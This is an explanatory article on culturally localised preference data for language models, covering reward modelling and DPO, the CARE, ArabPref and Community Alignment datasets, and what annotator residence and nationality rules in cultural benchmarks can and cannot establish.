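# Culturally localised preference data for language models: what annotator residence requirements can and cannot guarantee

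## How preference judgements train a language model, and what culture means here

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions in a way people find useful. Much of post-training relies on preference data, which records annotators' judgements about which of two or more candidate responses to the same prompt is better. Annotators are people paid or recruited to make these judgements.

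Preference data are culturally localised when their builders want the model to reflect the norms, knowledge or preferences of people in one named country or region. One way to do this is to restrict who can annotate. Under a residence requirement, annotators must live in the target country, or have lived there for a stated time. Under a language requirement, they must be native or proficient speakers of a stated language. Similar rules govern who writes and checks many evaluation benchmarks, which are sets of questions used to test a model rather than train it. Builders use these rules in both cases because models tend to favour some cultures and languages over others. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, reports that almost all of them found models were biased towards Western culture and English, or handled them better.

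### From one judgement to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Then they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by that score, to make the first model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

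*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) takes a shorter route that needs no separate reward model. Its dataset holds 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Nine language models answered each question, and a native speaker ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and scored each from 1 to 10. Annotators had a reference answer and instructions to score anything containing wrong information below 6. One question, in Chinese, asks whether it is appropriate in China to address older people by their first names. An answer that scored 9 explains that using the bare name often counts as disrespectful, and that people say "uncle", "auntie" or "grandpa" instead.

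Guo and colleagues then kept only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question, and labelled them chosen and rejected. This step discards most of the annotator's work, including the middle of the ranking and the scores themselves. In the study's main training method, a 9 paired with an 8 counts as much as a 9 paired with a 2.

For the Chinese run, the team trained on pairs like this one, drawn from 1,513 questions, and held back 150 questions about Chinese culture as a test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the test answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written references. The average score rose from 3.78 to 4.88 for Llama3.1-8B and from 6.49 to 6.89 for Gemma2-9B, both small models. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93), so the gains are probably real. But the scores measure closeness to a correct reference answer, so they are good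 evidence that the models now describe Chinese customs better and much weaker evidence about whose values the models express.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on choices, developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

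Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 80 prefer A. The best-fitting probability is 0.8, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Under the formula, the odds equal e raised to the reward difference, so the fitted difference is ln 4, about 1.39. A 60–40 split would give 0.41, and an even split would give zero.

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the prediction. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a high reward does not show that a response is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, rather than correct.

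The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. It gives the same 1.39 whether each of the 100 people picks A four times in five or 80 people always pick A and 20 always pick B. For a question about manners, these two cases describe very different countries. In the second, the 20 might come from one region or generation, and a single reward cannot represent their preference separately.

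### Direct preference optimisation

A reward model learns its scores by making the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choices as high as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the shorter route, known as DPO, which applies the same idea to the language model itself. For a prompt x with chosen response A and rejected response B, training tries to make this quantity small, on average over all the pairs:

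loss = −log σ( β·log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β·log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

π(A|x) is the probability that the model in training would produce A in reply to x, and π₀(A|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Their ratio shows how far training has moved the model towards A, and the matching ratio does the same for B. The loss falls when A's ratio rises relative to B's. β sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point, so with a larger β, a given reward difference corresponds to a smaller shift in probabilities. Because of the −log, minimising the loss makes the observed choice more probable.

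The two terms multiplied by β replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reason lies in the older procedure's objective. The older procedure maximises the model's average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. In the exact solution to that problem, the model's probability for a response is proportional to π₀ times e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss above.

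Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the difference is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.1. To reach the reward difference of 1.39 from the earlier example, the odds of A against B must then rise by a factor of 4 to the tenth power, roughly a million. The change per token is much smaller, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A becomes 1,024 times more likely and B 1,024 times less likely, and each is 200 tokens long, the average change per token is about 3.5 per cent.

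Training on 100 separate judgements of a pair, split 80 to 20, would pull the difference towards 1.39 and hold it there. But a dataset that keeps only one chosen and one rejected answer per question, as CARE does, doesn't show that some people might have chosen otherwise.

### Four things that "culture" covers

Work on culture and language models uses the word "culture" to mean at least four things, each of which can be illustrated with an example from China. The annotation guideline for CARE contains three of them.

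"Where was Confucius born?" tests factual knowledge. The answer is the State of Lu, now Qufu in Shandong province, and anyone with an encyclopaedia can check it from anywhere. Whether people need to bring their own toilet paper to public places tests everyday commonsense, which the guideline describes as what locals take for granted. The answer given is that they usually do, especially in older public toilets. The question about elders' first names concerns a social norm, a shared expectation about conduct that an annotator can know and still dislike.

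The remaining example is a survey item Guo and colleagues quote from CultureLLM, another training dataset. Respondents are asked, in Chinese, how strongly they agree that a main goal in life is to make their parents proud. Because this is a question about values, people in the same country give a range of answers, and no reference text could settle which one is correct.

CARE sorts its questions into five categories: entities, opinion, norms, commonsense and literacy (proverbs, slang and literature). The opinion category is closest to values, but the guideline defines it as subjective questions about cultural entities, such as what Confucius's main ideas were. So the improvements reported above concern facts, commonsense and norms, and have little to do with values as surveys measure them.

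Other researchers use different categories but still separate knowledge from values. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers and distinguishes nine cultural capabilities, including knowing about a culture, predicting how its members answer value surveys, and behaving in agreement with its values. It notes that improvement on one capability does not necessarily carry over to another. Of the papers that tried to improve a system, 82 per cent targeted exactly one capability, so the field has little direct evidence on whether improvements carry over.

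*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 evaluation benchmarks, not preference datasets, by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias. "Preference" there means shared moral, social or political attitudes. In "preference data", it means an annotator's choice of one response over another, which the annotator may make simply because the response gets Confucius's birthplace right.

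Values raise a further difficulty because how they are expressed depends on the setting. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, told GPT-4o to respond as someone from a given country to 72 two-option survey questions, and compared its answers with those of real respondents. For China, the similarity score was 0.60 when the model gave only an option number and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so little can be concluded from the difference. But when the model had to write an editorial or speak at a forum, 40 per cent of its China responses took no classifiable side. A model's survey answers can therefore match a country's without showing what it would write in another setting, such as a letter to somebody's parents.

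### Why datasets use countries

Dataset builders cannot record culture directly, so they record a proxy for it. Of the 90 papers in the 2024 survey, 37 used geographical region as the proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. Chakraborty and colleagues found language, region, nationality and demographic group used as proxies in their larger, later collection. They warn that these proxies capture different aspects of culture and can hide the diversity within a group.

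*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for preferring regions to languages. First, languages do not correspond neatly to cultures, since English speakers share no single set of values and one culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries. Second, models are more fluent in some languages than in others, so weak grammar may lower a model's score for cultural fit when the test is in the local language.

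The plainest reason is that a project can ask annotators for their country of residence, record the answer and recruit to a quota. Place is also easier to agree on than culture. In *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled samples of training text in seven language sets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 on which kind of culture, if any, a text involved. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 on which place the text concerned, except in the Korean set, where agreement on place was 0.47.

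Country is easy to record, but that does not make it a sound substitute for culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that states are political constructions whose borders cut across ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and that benchmark builders often treat a few annotators as representative of everyone in a country. They would still keep the nation as one of several layers of description. It likewise seems reasonable for dataset builders to recruit by country, provided nobody mistakes country for the culture they meant to capture.

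### The inference from residence to values

A builder who recruits residents and concludes that the trained model reflects their country is relying on an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. People who live in the target country know its norms.
2. When they choose between responses they draw on that knowledge, or else on their own values, and the builder knows which.
3. The people recruited resemble the country's population.
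4. The candidate responses include what those people would choose.
5. Pooling, which combines many annotators' judgements into one training signal, and the training that follows preserve their choices.
6. Therefore the trained model reflects the country's norms or values.

The conclusion depends on every premise, but a residence requirement directly affects only the one about what annotators know. It has no effect on the candidate responses. If all nine models had recommended calling elders by their first names, the annotator would still have had to rank one of those answers first, and training would have made that answer more likely. The other premises are also uncertain. The open questions Lambert lists for the field include whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether the preferences collected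 show up in the finished model.

The importance of each premise depends on which sense of culture is meant. For Confucius's birthplace, one informed annotator is enough, whether or not that person resembles the average citizen. For elders' names, the annotator must know the rule and report it even if everyone in their own home ignores it. For the question about making parents proud, knowledge of the country hardly matters. A dataset of national values has to capture what proportion of people agree with the statement, and two annotators who both agree cannot show whether that proportion is 95 per cent or 55 per cent.

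## How culturally localised preference datasets are built

A preference dataset needs prompts, candidate responses and people to judge them. Builders who want the data to reflect a country can draw on that country for any of these, and three recent datasets do so in different ways. CARE's prompts are questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. ArabPref, from *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026), pairs recommended with discouraged conduct for each of the 22 countries of the Arab League. Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has no particular cultural subject. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) built it from everyday chatbot conversations with residents of five countries, as they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

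| | CARE | ArabPref | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Coverage | Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture | 22 Arab League countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Source of prompts | Existing datasets, plus new questions by native speakers | Topics matched to countries, with content from travel advice and CultureBank | A language model, plus the annotators themselves |
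| Source of responses | Nine language models | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| People judging | 9 main annotators, 9 second raters on a sample | 40 reviewers, for the test data | 3,603 residents |
| Size | 3,490 questions, 31.7k responses | 31,060 training pairs, 6,264 test pairs | 233,319 comparisons |
| Release | Announced on GitHub | Announced, without a link | Available on Hugging Face |

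### Where the prompts come from

Guo and colleagues started from questions that other projects had collected. Their largest source was Aya, a multilingual set of questions and answers written by native speakers. Much of Aya has no connection with culture (one question asks how many hearts an octopus has), so the annotators went through it by hand and kept 27 per cent of the Chinese items, 18 per cent of the Japanese and only 3 per cent of the Arabic (457 of 14,210). CIDAR, a similar dataset for Arabic alone, supplied another 162 questions. The team also translated 171 questions across the three cultures from four English-language collections of cultural knowledge.

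These sources had few questions about social norms or everyday commonsense. Of the 575 questions on Chinese culture that came from Aya, 224 concerned cultural entities, such as a famous rice wine, and 231 concerned proverbs, slang and literature. Only three concerned social norms, and two concerned everyday commonsense. To fill this gap, native speakers who had lived abroad searched sites such as Reddit, Zhihu and RedNote for posts about moving between countries, using phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". They used these posts as inspiration for about 650 new questions.

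Drawing on posts about culture shock is a sensible way to find customs that locals don't notice. One question in CARE is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do, and someone who has only been to cinemas in China might never think of asking it. But these posts record contrasts between two countries, so customs that China shares with the poster's new home are unlikely to appear, as are customs that differ between Chinese provinces. The finished dataset is mostly national in scope, with only 101 of its 3,490 questions concerning a region within a country.

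Guo and colleagues also left out highly sensitive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, because people's personal views on them diverge. They preferred questions with a widely shared answer. "Do Chinese people like stinky tofu?" qualifies because an answer can report that some do and many don't, and where the dish is popular. This makes ratings easier to compare, as the team notes, but it also removes many of the questions on which a country's residents would have disagreed, so the dataset can't show how their views differ.

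Thirty-six per cent of the questions (1,245) are about other cultures, including those of the United States and Germany. The proportion is higher in the data used to train the Chinese models. CARE has 825 questions on Chinese culture, 675 of them outside the test set. At least 838 of the 1,513 Chinese training questions, or 55 per cent, are therefore about other places, on which growing up in China gives an annotator no special authority.

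ArabPref is more systematic. Liang and colleagues drew up 200 topics ("aspects") in 16 categories and matched them with countries. The topics range from handshakes and condolence visits to WhatsApp voice notes and whether to take the front or back seat of a taxi. They chose this design because they object to treating Arabic speakers as one group. CARE has a single "Arab" category, with two main annotators. In ArabPref, accepted conduct varies by country, and for alcohol it ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia to liberal consumption in Lebanon.

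The raw material was all in English and came from two sources. One was a set of web pages that the team filtered by hand: travel blogs, etiquette guides and official travel advice, including that of the US, British and Canadian governments. The other was CultureBank, which CARE also used, a knowledge base built from what online communities write about customs.

The list of web pages has entries for 13 countries and a few for the Arab world in general. It has none for Iraq, Oman, Bahrain, Qatar, Somalia, Kuwait, Djibouti, the Comoros or Mauritania. Those nine countries account for 4,470 of the 15,530 English training pairs, or 29 per cent. The content of those pairs presumably came from CultureBank, the general guides, or what the drafting model already contained.

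Travel advice is also written from a visitor's point of view. In one ArabPref prompt, somebody who wants to visit a family in Egypt asks about bringing gifts, and the dataset's topics include tourist pricing and women travellers. The preferred answer about alcohol in Algeria is that it is safest not to possess any. That is reasonable advice for a tourist, but it doesn't show what Algerians do or what they would want a model to say to them.

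Most prompts in Community Alignment, by contrast, have no link to a country. Meta's team used the company's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to generate everyday chatbot requests, covering writing, recommendations, life advice, planning and curiosity about AI. The team instructed the model to avoid politics, hate speech, human rights, and physical and mental health. They also told it to be specific, so a request for help with a company culture statement, for example, specified a luxury hair salon chain. Professional translators put the resulting 1,146 English prompts into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

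Annotators began with ready-made prompts and then moved on to conversations of their own. For these, they were told to raise something that was important to them or represented their values, and the suggested topics included religion, family and politics. Every conversation ran for two to four turns, and the annotator wrote every prompt after the first. Choices can be compared directly between annotators who saw the same ready-made prompt. The annotators' own prompts are closer to what residents would ask, but two people rarely ask the same question, so a difference between their choices may come from the question.

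### Where the responses come from

CARE's nine models came from five developers. Five were large (GPT-4o, Llama3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma2-27B and Mistral-Large), and four were smaller models from the same families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The nine models produced 31,410 of the 31.7k responses, a total that also includes human-written answers. Because the models differ so much in strength, some of the gap between high-rated and low-rated answers must reflect general competence. For example, a small model may rank last on a question about Chinese weddings because it writes poor Chinese.

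The native speakers also prepared the reference answers. Where an older source said only that a Chinese bride's dress is red, the guideline called for an answer explaining that red is traditional, that many brides choose white, pink or blue, and that some have one dress in the Chinese style and another in the Western style. Raters scored the models against these references, so a narrow reference would have lowered the score of a model that described the variety correctly.

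To build ArabPref, Liang and colleagues gave one model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, the source material for a country and a topic, and had it write both a preferred and a discouraged behaviour. For gifts in Egypt, the preferred text recommends bringing something small, such as pastries or fruit, while the discouraged text describes arriving with nothing or bringing something extravagant. Because the model wrote each text as either preferred or discouraged, nobody had to compare the two to decide which was better.

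Three automatic filters followed. The first removed anything not in English. The second used MinHash to remove entries that shared most of their wording with another. The third turned each behaviour into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and removed entries whose similarity to another exceeded 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. This left 15,530 English pairs for training and 3,894 for testing, with no country-and-topic combination in both. Automatic translation into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share, doubled the training set to 31,060 pairs, so only 15,530 of its comparisons are distinct.

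In Community Alignment, annotators in every country chose among responses from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was made by an American company. The model produced four responses at each turn and was instructed to make them represent diverse values. In the first turn, one of the four was the model's ordinary answer.

### Who makes the judgements

CARE's main annotators were two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers. The Chinese and Arab annotators were international students, and the Japanese annotators were workers with degrees who had lived abroad. The stated pay was $18 an hour. The same people filtered the sources, searched for new questions and rated the models' answers, so one person's idea of Chinese culture could enter the dataset at three stages. CARE has 1,718 questions in Chinese, each with nine model answers, so if the two Chinese annotators shared the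 rating equally, each scored about 7,700 answers.

A second group of four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese raters each scored a sample of answers to 75 questions, 15 from each of CARE's five categories. Comparing their scores with the first group's is a useful test of whether the first group's ratings were careless or eccentric.

CARE's contributors came from the target cultures and knew them well, but many were living elsewhere when they worked on it. That seems adequate for questions about what a proverb means. Living abroad may even help with everyday customs, since people who have lived in two countries can see which habits of the first are unusual. But customs change, and a student who left home several years ago may describe the country as it was then.

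A professional language-services company supplied ArabPref's 40 reviewers, two or three for each country, and 95 per cent of them lived in their native country. For each pair, a reviewer read the prompt and the two behaviours, and marked the entry "accept" or "reject". Reasons for rejecting included a behaviour that was irrelevant, wrongly classified or neutral. Reviewers had to rely on their own experience of the country and were not allowed to use a chatbot.

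### What ArabPref's reviewers checked

It is not obvious at first whether these reviewers saw the training data. In one passage, Liang and colleagues describe refining the draft preference data through a large human annotation project and mention no limit. Their fuller account of the safeguards, however, covers only test pairs and multiple-choice questions. The full counts of pairs they give for each stage almost answer the question.

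| | After the automatic filters | Final English set | Final Arabic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 15,530 | 15,530 | 15,530 |
| Test pairs | 3,894 | 3,300 | 2,964 |

The reviewers rejected 594 of the 3,894 English test pairs, or 15.25 per cent, which is the rejection rate the paper reports for the dataset. They then checked the Arabic translations of the accepted pairs and removed another 336. The training set lost no pairs at either stage. If reviewers had checked it, they must have accepted all 15,530 pairs and their translations, while rejecting almost one in six of the test pairs from the same process. It is far more likely that nobody checked the training set.

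If the training pairs were as unreliable as the test pairs, about 2,400 of the 15,530 English ones would have failed a review. The failures would be concentrated in certain countries. Reviewers accepted all 329 test pairs for Egypt and 134 of 135 for Oman, but rejected 86 of 137 for Djibouti and 112 of 144 for Somalia. Somalia has 488 English training pairs, and at the same rejection rate, about 380 of them would describe conduct that a Somali reviewer does not recognise as preferred or discouraged. These projections are rough because the training pairs cover different topics and because, with two or three reviewers per country, a strict reviewer could account for part of the difference between countries.

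ArabPref's residence policy covers the people who approved the test set. The training pairs have the format of preference data, but they contain a language model's summary of English-language sources, and no resident appears to have judged them.

A test that residents have checked is still valuable because it can show whether training on such material moves a model towards answers that people in the country accept. If it does, the cheap method has worked to that extent. But although 95 per cent of the reviewers live in their native countries, that is no reason to think the model learned from residents.

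Reviewers could remove a pair from the test but not add one, so the test also lacks any norm that no travel blog or CultureBank entry mentions. ArabPref includes an evaluation benchmark of 1,984 multiple-choice questions, half in each language, which reviewers answered from their own experience. According to the guideline, the team would then drop any question on which the reviewers' answers disagreed with the existing data, rather than change the answer key. This makes the benchmark cleaner but loses the cases in which residents had something to correct.

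### Recruiting and screening thousands of annotators

Community Alignment is the only one of the three whose training data consists of choices that residents made on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators through a data-labelling company, which set hourly pay between $28 and $90 depending on country and education. Of the 3,603 annotators, 1,192 were in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. They worked in two waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October 2025. For the second wave, the team sought out groups that were under-represented in the first.

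The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, or about one comparison per turn. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four responses. Pairing the chosen response with each of the other three for DPO would turn the 233,319 comparisons into about 700,000 pairs. These pairs would not all be independent, because each group of three comes from a single decision.

With so many annotators working for hourly pay, the main worry was that some would click through without reading. All annotators therefore began with ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Around 9 per cent of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other responses might be a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.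 Annotators worked in groups of 500 from the same country and language, and a group could move on only when it had passed at least 85 per cent of its tests.

Annotators in training also had to explain every choice in writing. Auditors read the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations and graded them high, medium or low, and again 85 per cent had to reach at least medium. During the main collection, the team asked for explanations for 28 per cent of annotations. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, who pasted in text, or who seemed to be using AI tools to write them. In total it removed more than 350 annotators, about a tenth of the number who appear in the dataset.

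These checks are good evidence that the annotators read what they were judging, but a careful reader anywhere can tell an essay from a recipe, whatever their culture. The explanations come closer to being evidence about culture, since they sometimes state what a person valued in a response. However, annotators had to write them in English so that the company's auditors could grade them in every region, and the whole screening process favoured people comfortable in English.

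For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same set of responses, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a first for a preference dataset. In CARE, one main annotator's ratings generally represent a whole culture, except in the double-rated sample. Collecting several people's choices on the same responses can reveal disagreement, but ten people give only a rough estimate of its extent. If eight out of ten chose the same response, the true share in the population they came from could plausibly be from about 49 to 94 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample.

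The same paper reports a survey in which 15,000 people also chose between responses. The sample was nationally representative of the same five countries on several characteristics. The polling company YouGov recruited these people separately from the 3,603 annotators, so the survey's sample does not make the dataset representative.

### Native-language data without a cultural aim

Some datasets use native speakers or native-language text for a different purpose. IndoPref, from 2025, contains human-written comparisons in Indonesian across several domains. Liang and colleagues say it focuses mainly on whether responses are natural and of good quality, rather than whether they fit Indonesian norms. For example, when an Indonesian annotator prefers the more fluent of two answers about tax forms, the choice records a native speaker's preference but provides little information about Indonesia.

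HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia published in 2025, contains general-purpose conversations. Its prompts and responses were originally in several languages, and people supplied the preference labels. Guo and colleagues used about 1,100 Chinese and 200 Japanese pairs from it as a comparison for CARE. They count it among the few public multilingual datasets that rely on neither translation nor AI ratings.

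For the same comparison, Guo and colleagues also used machine-translated versions of two English datasets, UltraFeedback (in Chinese and Arabic) and OpenOrca (in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese). GPT-4 had ranked the responses in UltraFeedback. OpenOrca labels GPT-4's response as better than a Llama model's without comparing the two. A developer could download either dataset in Chinese and have thousands of preference pairs that no Chinese speaker had judged.

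### What developers disclose about their annotators

Large developers have published some of their own preference data, with widely varying amounts of information about the annotators. In a comparison of public datasets, Zhang and colleagues list Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data from 2022, which has 169,352 comparisons, all in English. These came from 115 people, 28 of whom produced most of them. The public version doesn't show which annotator made each choice, so outside researchers can't check whether the 28 agreed with the rest, or how the result would change without them. The annotator counts also don't show where the annotators lived.

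Meta disclosed much more about Community Alignment. It published each annotator's choices separately, with written explanations for 44 per cent of comparisons. The paper breaks down the annotators in each country by age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. It also reports the pay, the instructions, the reasons for removing people, and where recruitment fell short of its targets. A researcher can therefore select the Brazilian annotators, check their demographics, and decide how far to trust a conclusion about Brazil.

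Meta offers Community Alignment as a resource for research on how models can serve people with different preferences. Its documentation covers the people who made that dataset, but does not establish who judged the responses that shaped Meta's commercial models, which countries those people lived in, or whether anyone asked them where they lived.

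## What a residence requirement selects for

A person can be tied to a country in several ways, and a residence requirement picks out only some of them. For example, a woman might have been born in Morocco to Algerian parents, moved to France at 12, become a French citizen, and lived and worked in Belgium for the past three years. If asked which culture she belonged to, she might name any of the four. A dataset builder could count her as a local annotator for any of them, depending on whether the recruitment form asks about birthplace, parents' country, nationality or current residence.

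Each fact about an annotator's background is evidence of something different. Current residence suggests that she encounters today's prices, manners and slang, and length of residence suggests how long she has had to learn them. Birthplace is a rough guide to where she spent early childhood, since some families leave within months. Nationality is a legal status that people can inherit from a country they have never lived in. Parentage affects what she learned at home, such as which holidays to keep and how to speak to her grandparents. Self-described culture records which group she identifies with, and no document can prove or disprove it.

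Most people live in the country where they were born. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gathered preference data from 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and 88 per cent of them lived in their country of birth. The other 180 or so were spread over many countries, so there are too few to show for any one country whether birthplace or residence better predicts what people prefer. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by region of birth when they studied which topics people raised with chatbots, but grouping them by residence would have produced much the same groups.

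A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), brought back 530 of these people. Only 24 of them were born in Mexico, and 24 lived there. For New Zealand the figures were 25 and 31, so a comparison of people born there with people living there might depend on as few as six individuals. If Mexican participants in such a dataset prefer a certain kind of answer, the reason could be their childhood, schooling, family or present surroundings, and the data cannot show which.

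### How the published rules differ

Most published residence rules come from evaluation benchmarks. Among preference datasets, ArabPref has an unusually explicit rule, though it applied to the people who checked the test data and apparently not to the training data. Liang and colleagues wanted reviewers living in their native countries "whenever possible", and 38 of the 40 did. The other two were native speakers who had lived in the "target region" for more than 15 years. It is unclear whether "region" means the country or a wider area such as the Gulf. On the wider reading, a Syrian who had spent 16 years in Dubai could judge what is appropriate in Kuwait. Each country had only two or three reviewers, so one such person would account for a third or half of the reviewing for that country.

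Some benchmark builders define the residence requirement as a share of a person's life. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended a test of everyday cultural knowledge to 17 more pairings of a language with a place, and for each they recruited five speakers who had spent at least half of their lives in the region. The region can be smaller than a country, as in the new pairing of Basque with the Basque Country, so a Basque speaker who grew up in Madrid could fail the requirement without ever having left Spain. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in stories, ideas and advice written by language models, applies the same fraction to whole countries. Its 44 annotators had each spent at least half of their lives in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh.

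Other projects set a fixed number of years. *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relied on teams in eight Asian countries whose members had lived there for more than ten years. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also required ten years, and required both parents to be natives living in the same country. Its annotators, two for each of five countries, judged whether a model's statements about local customs were correct and specific to the country. The condition on parents selects people who learned the same country's customs at home and outside it. It would exclude a woman who has lived in Osaka all her life but has one Japanese and one Brazilian parent. Read literally, it would also exclude anyone whose parents have retired abroad.

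Researchers can select annotators by identity and nationality instead of requiring a minimum number of years in a country. Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *VIDEONORMS*, a benchmark of social norms in American and Chinese television clips, and wanted annotators who belonged to only one culture. They asked candidates where they were born, how long they had lived in their current country, whether they grew up with a single language, and whether they saw themselves as monocultural or multicultural. All six annotators they describe had lived in their country since birth, but the researchers do not state a minimum length of residence.

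Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators by nationality for *Culturally-Aware Conversations*. They had 24 people from eight countries choose the most suitable of five replies in short conversations. Sixteen came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and had to describe a cultural background that matched the nationality on their Prolific record. The other eight were volunteers at the researchers' own American university, including two of the three Chinese annotators and two of the three Korean ones. The researchers told everyone to think of the culture they grew up in, which suits people who live abroad but has them answer about the past. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that nationality and language are only proxies for culture.

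*CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a translation benchmark, has the loosest rule. Its annotators had to live in the place concerned or have lived there at some time, with no minimum stay. Each of the benchmark's 27 combinations of language and place had one annotator. A few, such as Hindi in Germany and Mandarin in Britain, involve a language that migrants brought with them. A migrant is probably best placed to say how Hindi speakers in Germany write about their surroundings, and a rule requiring annotators to have German parents would exclude the people the data are about.

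A stated rule is also an unreliable guide to who did the work. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in 14 languages, describes its 15 annotators as native speakers, or near-native speakers with more than five consecutive years of residence and study in the language community. Four of the annotators it lists do not fit this description. The Japanese annotator was a Chinese national with ten years of study and one year of residence. The Korean and Spanish annotators, also Chinese nationals, are listed with years of study and no residence, and the English annotator had exactly five years. Each of the four was the only annotator for their language. Models did comparatively badly on the Japanese questions, and some of the difficulty may have come from flaws in the questions rather than from their Japanese content.

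*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning questions set in 20 countries, shows the opposite pattern. Its annotators needed only "substantial lived experience", for example from growing up in the country or living there now. Yet of the 40 annotators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, 30 had lived in the country all their lives, nine for at least 20 years, and one for between 10 and 19. From the stated rules alone, a reader would have guessed that CulturALL's annotators had the deeper local experience.

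| Source | Kind of data | Tie to the country | Could someone who has left qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Preference dataset (test data) | Lives in native country; otherwise a native speaker with over 15 years in the region | Not under the main policy |
| Kirk and colleagues | Preference dataset | No minimum stay; birthplace and residence both recorded | Yes |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | Benchmark | Half of life in the region | Yes |
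| *JuICE* | Benchmark | Half of life in the country | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Benchmark | More than ten years in the country | No, since the teams worked in the country |
| Tonga and colleagues | Ratings of model output | Ten years, and both parents natives living there | Yes, as worded |
| Lin and colleagues | Benchmark | Native speaker, or over five consecutive years in the language community | Yes |
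| Varimalla and colleagues | Benchmark | One language and one culture; all six were lifelong residents | None did |
| Havaldar and colleagues | Benchmark | Nationality that matches self-described culture | Yes |
| Elsetohy and colleagues | Benchmark | Grew up there, lives there now, or both | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Translation benchmark | Lives or has lived there | Yes |

Several of the "residence" rules in the table require only past exposure to the country, so an annotator may no longer live there. A builder who needs up-to-date knowledge would have to require current residence separately.

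### Five hard cases

The choice of rule matters for people with mixed ties to a country, but not for a lifelong resident with local parents and a local passport. The next table applies five of the rules to five people with mixed ties, leaving aside any language requirement and assuming that separate stays in a country can be added together.

| Person | More than ten years | Half of life | Ten years and both parents | Nationality | Lives in native country |
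|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent emigrant: aged 30, left at 28 | Passes | Passes | Passes if both parents stayed | Passes | Fails |
| Returnee: aged 40, left at 5, came back at 34 | Passes (11 years) | Fails (28%) | Depends on the parents | Passes | Passes |
| Migrant worker: aged 42, arrived at 26 | Passes (16 years) | Fails (38%) | Fails | Fails unless naturalised | Fails |
| Early-career migrant: aged 32, arrived at 20 | Passes (12 years) | Fails (38%) | Fails | Fails unless naturalised | Fails |
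| Lifelong resident from a linguistic minority | Passes | Passes | Passes if both parents are natives living there | Passes | Passes |

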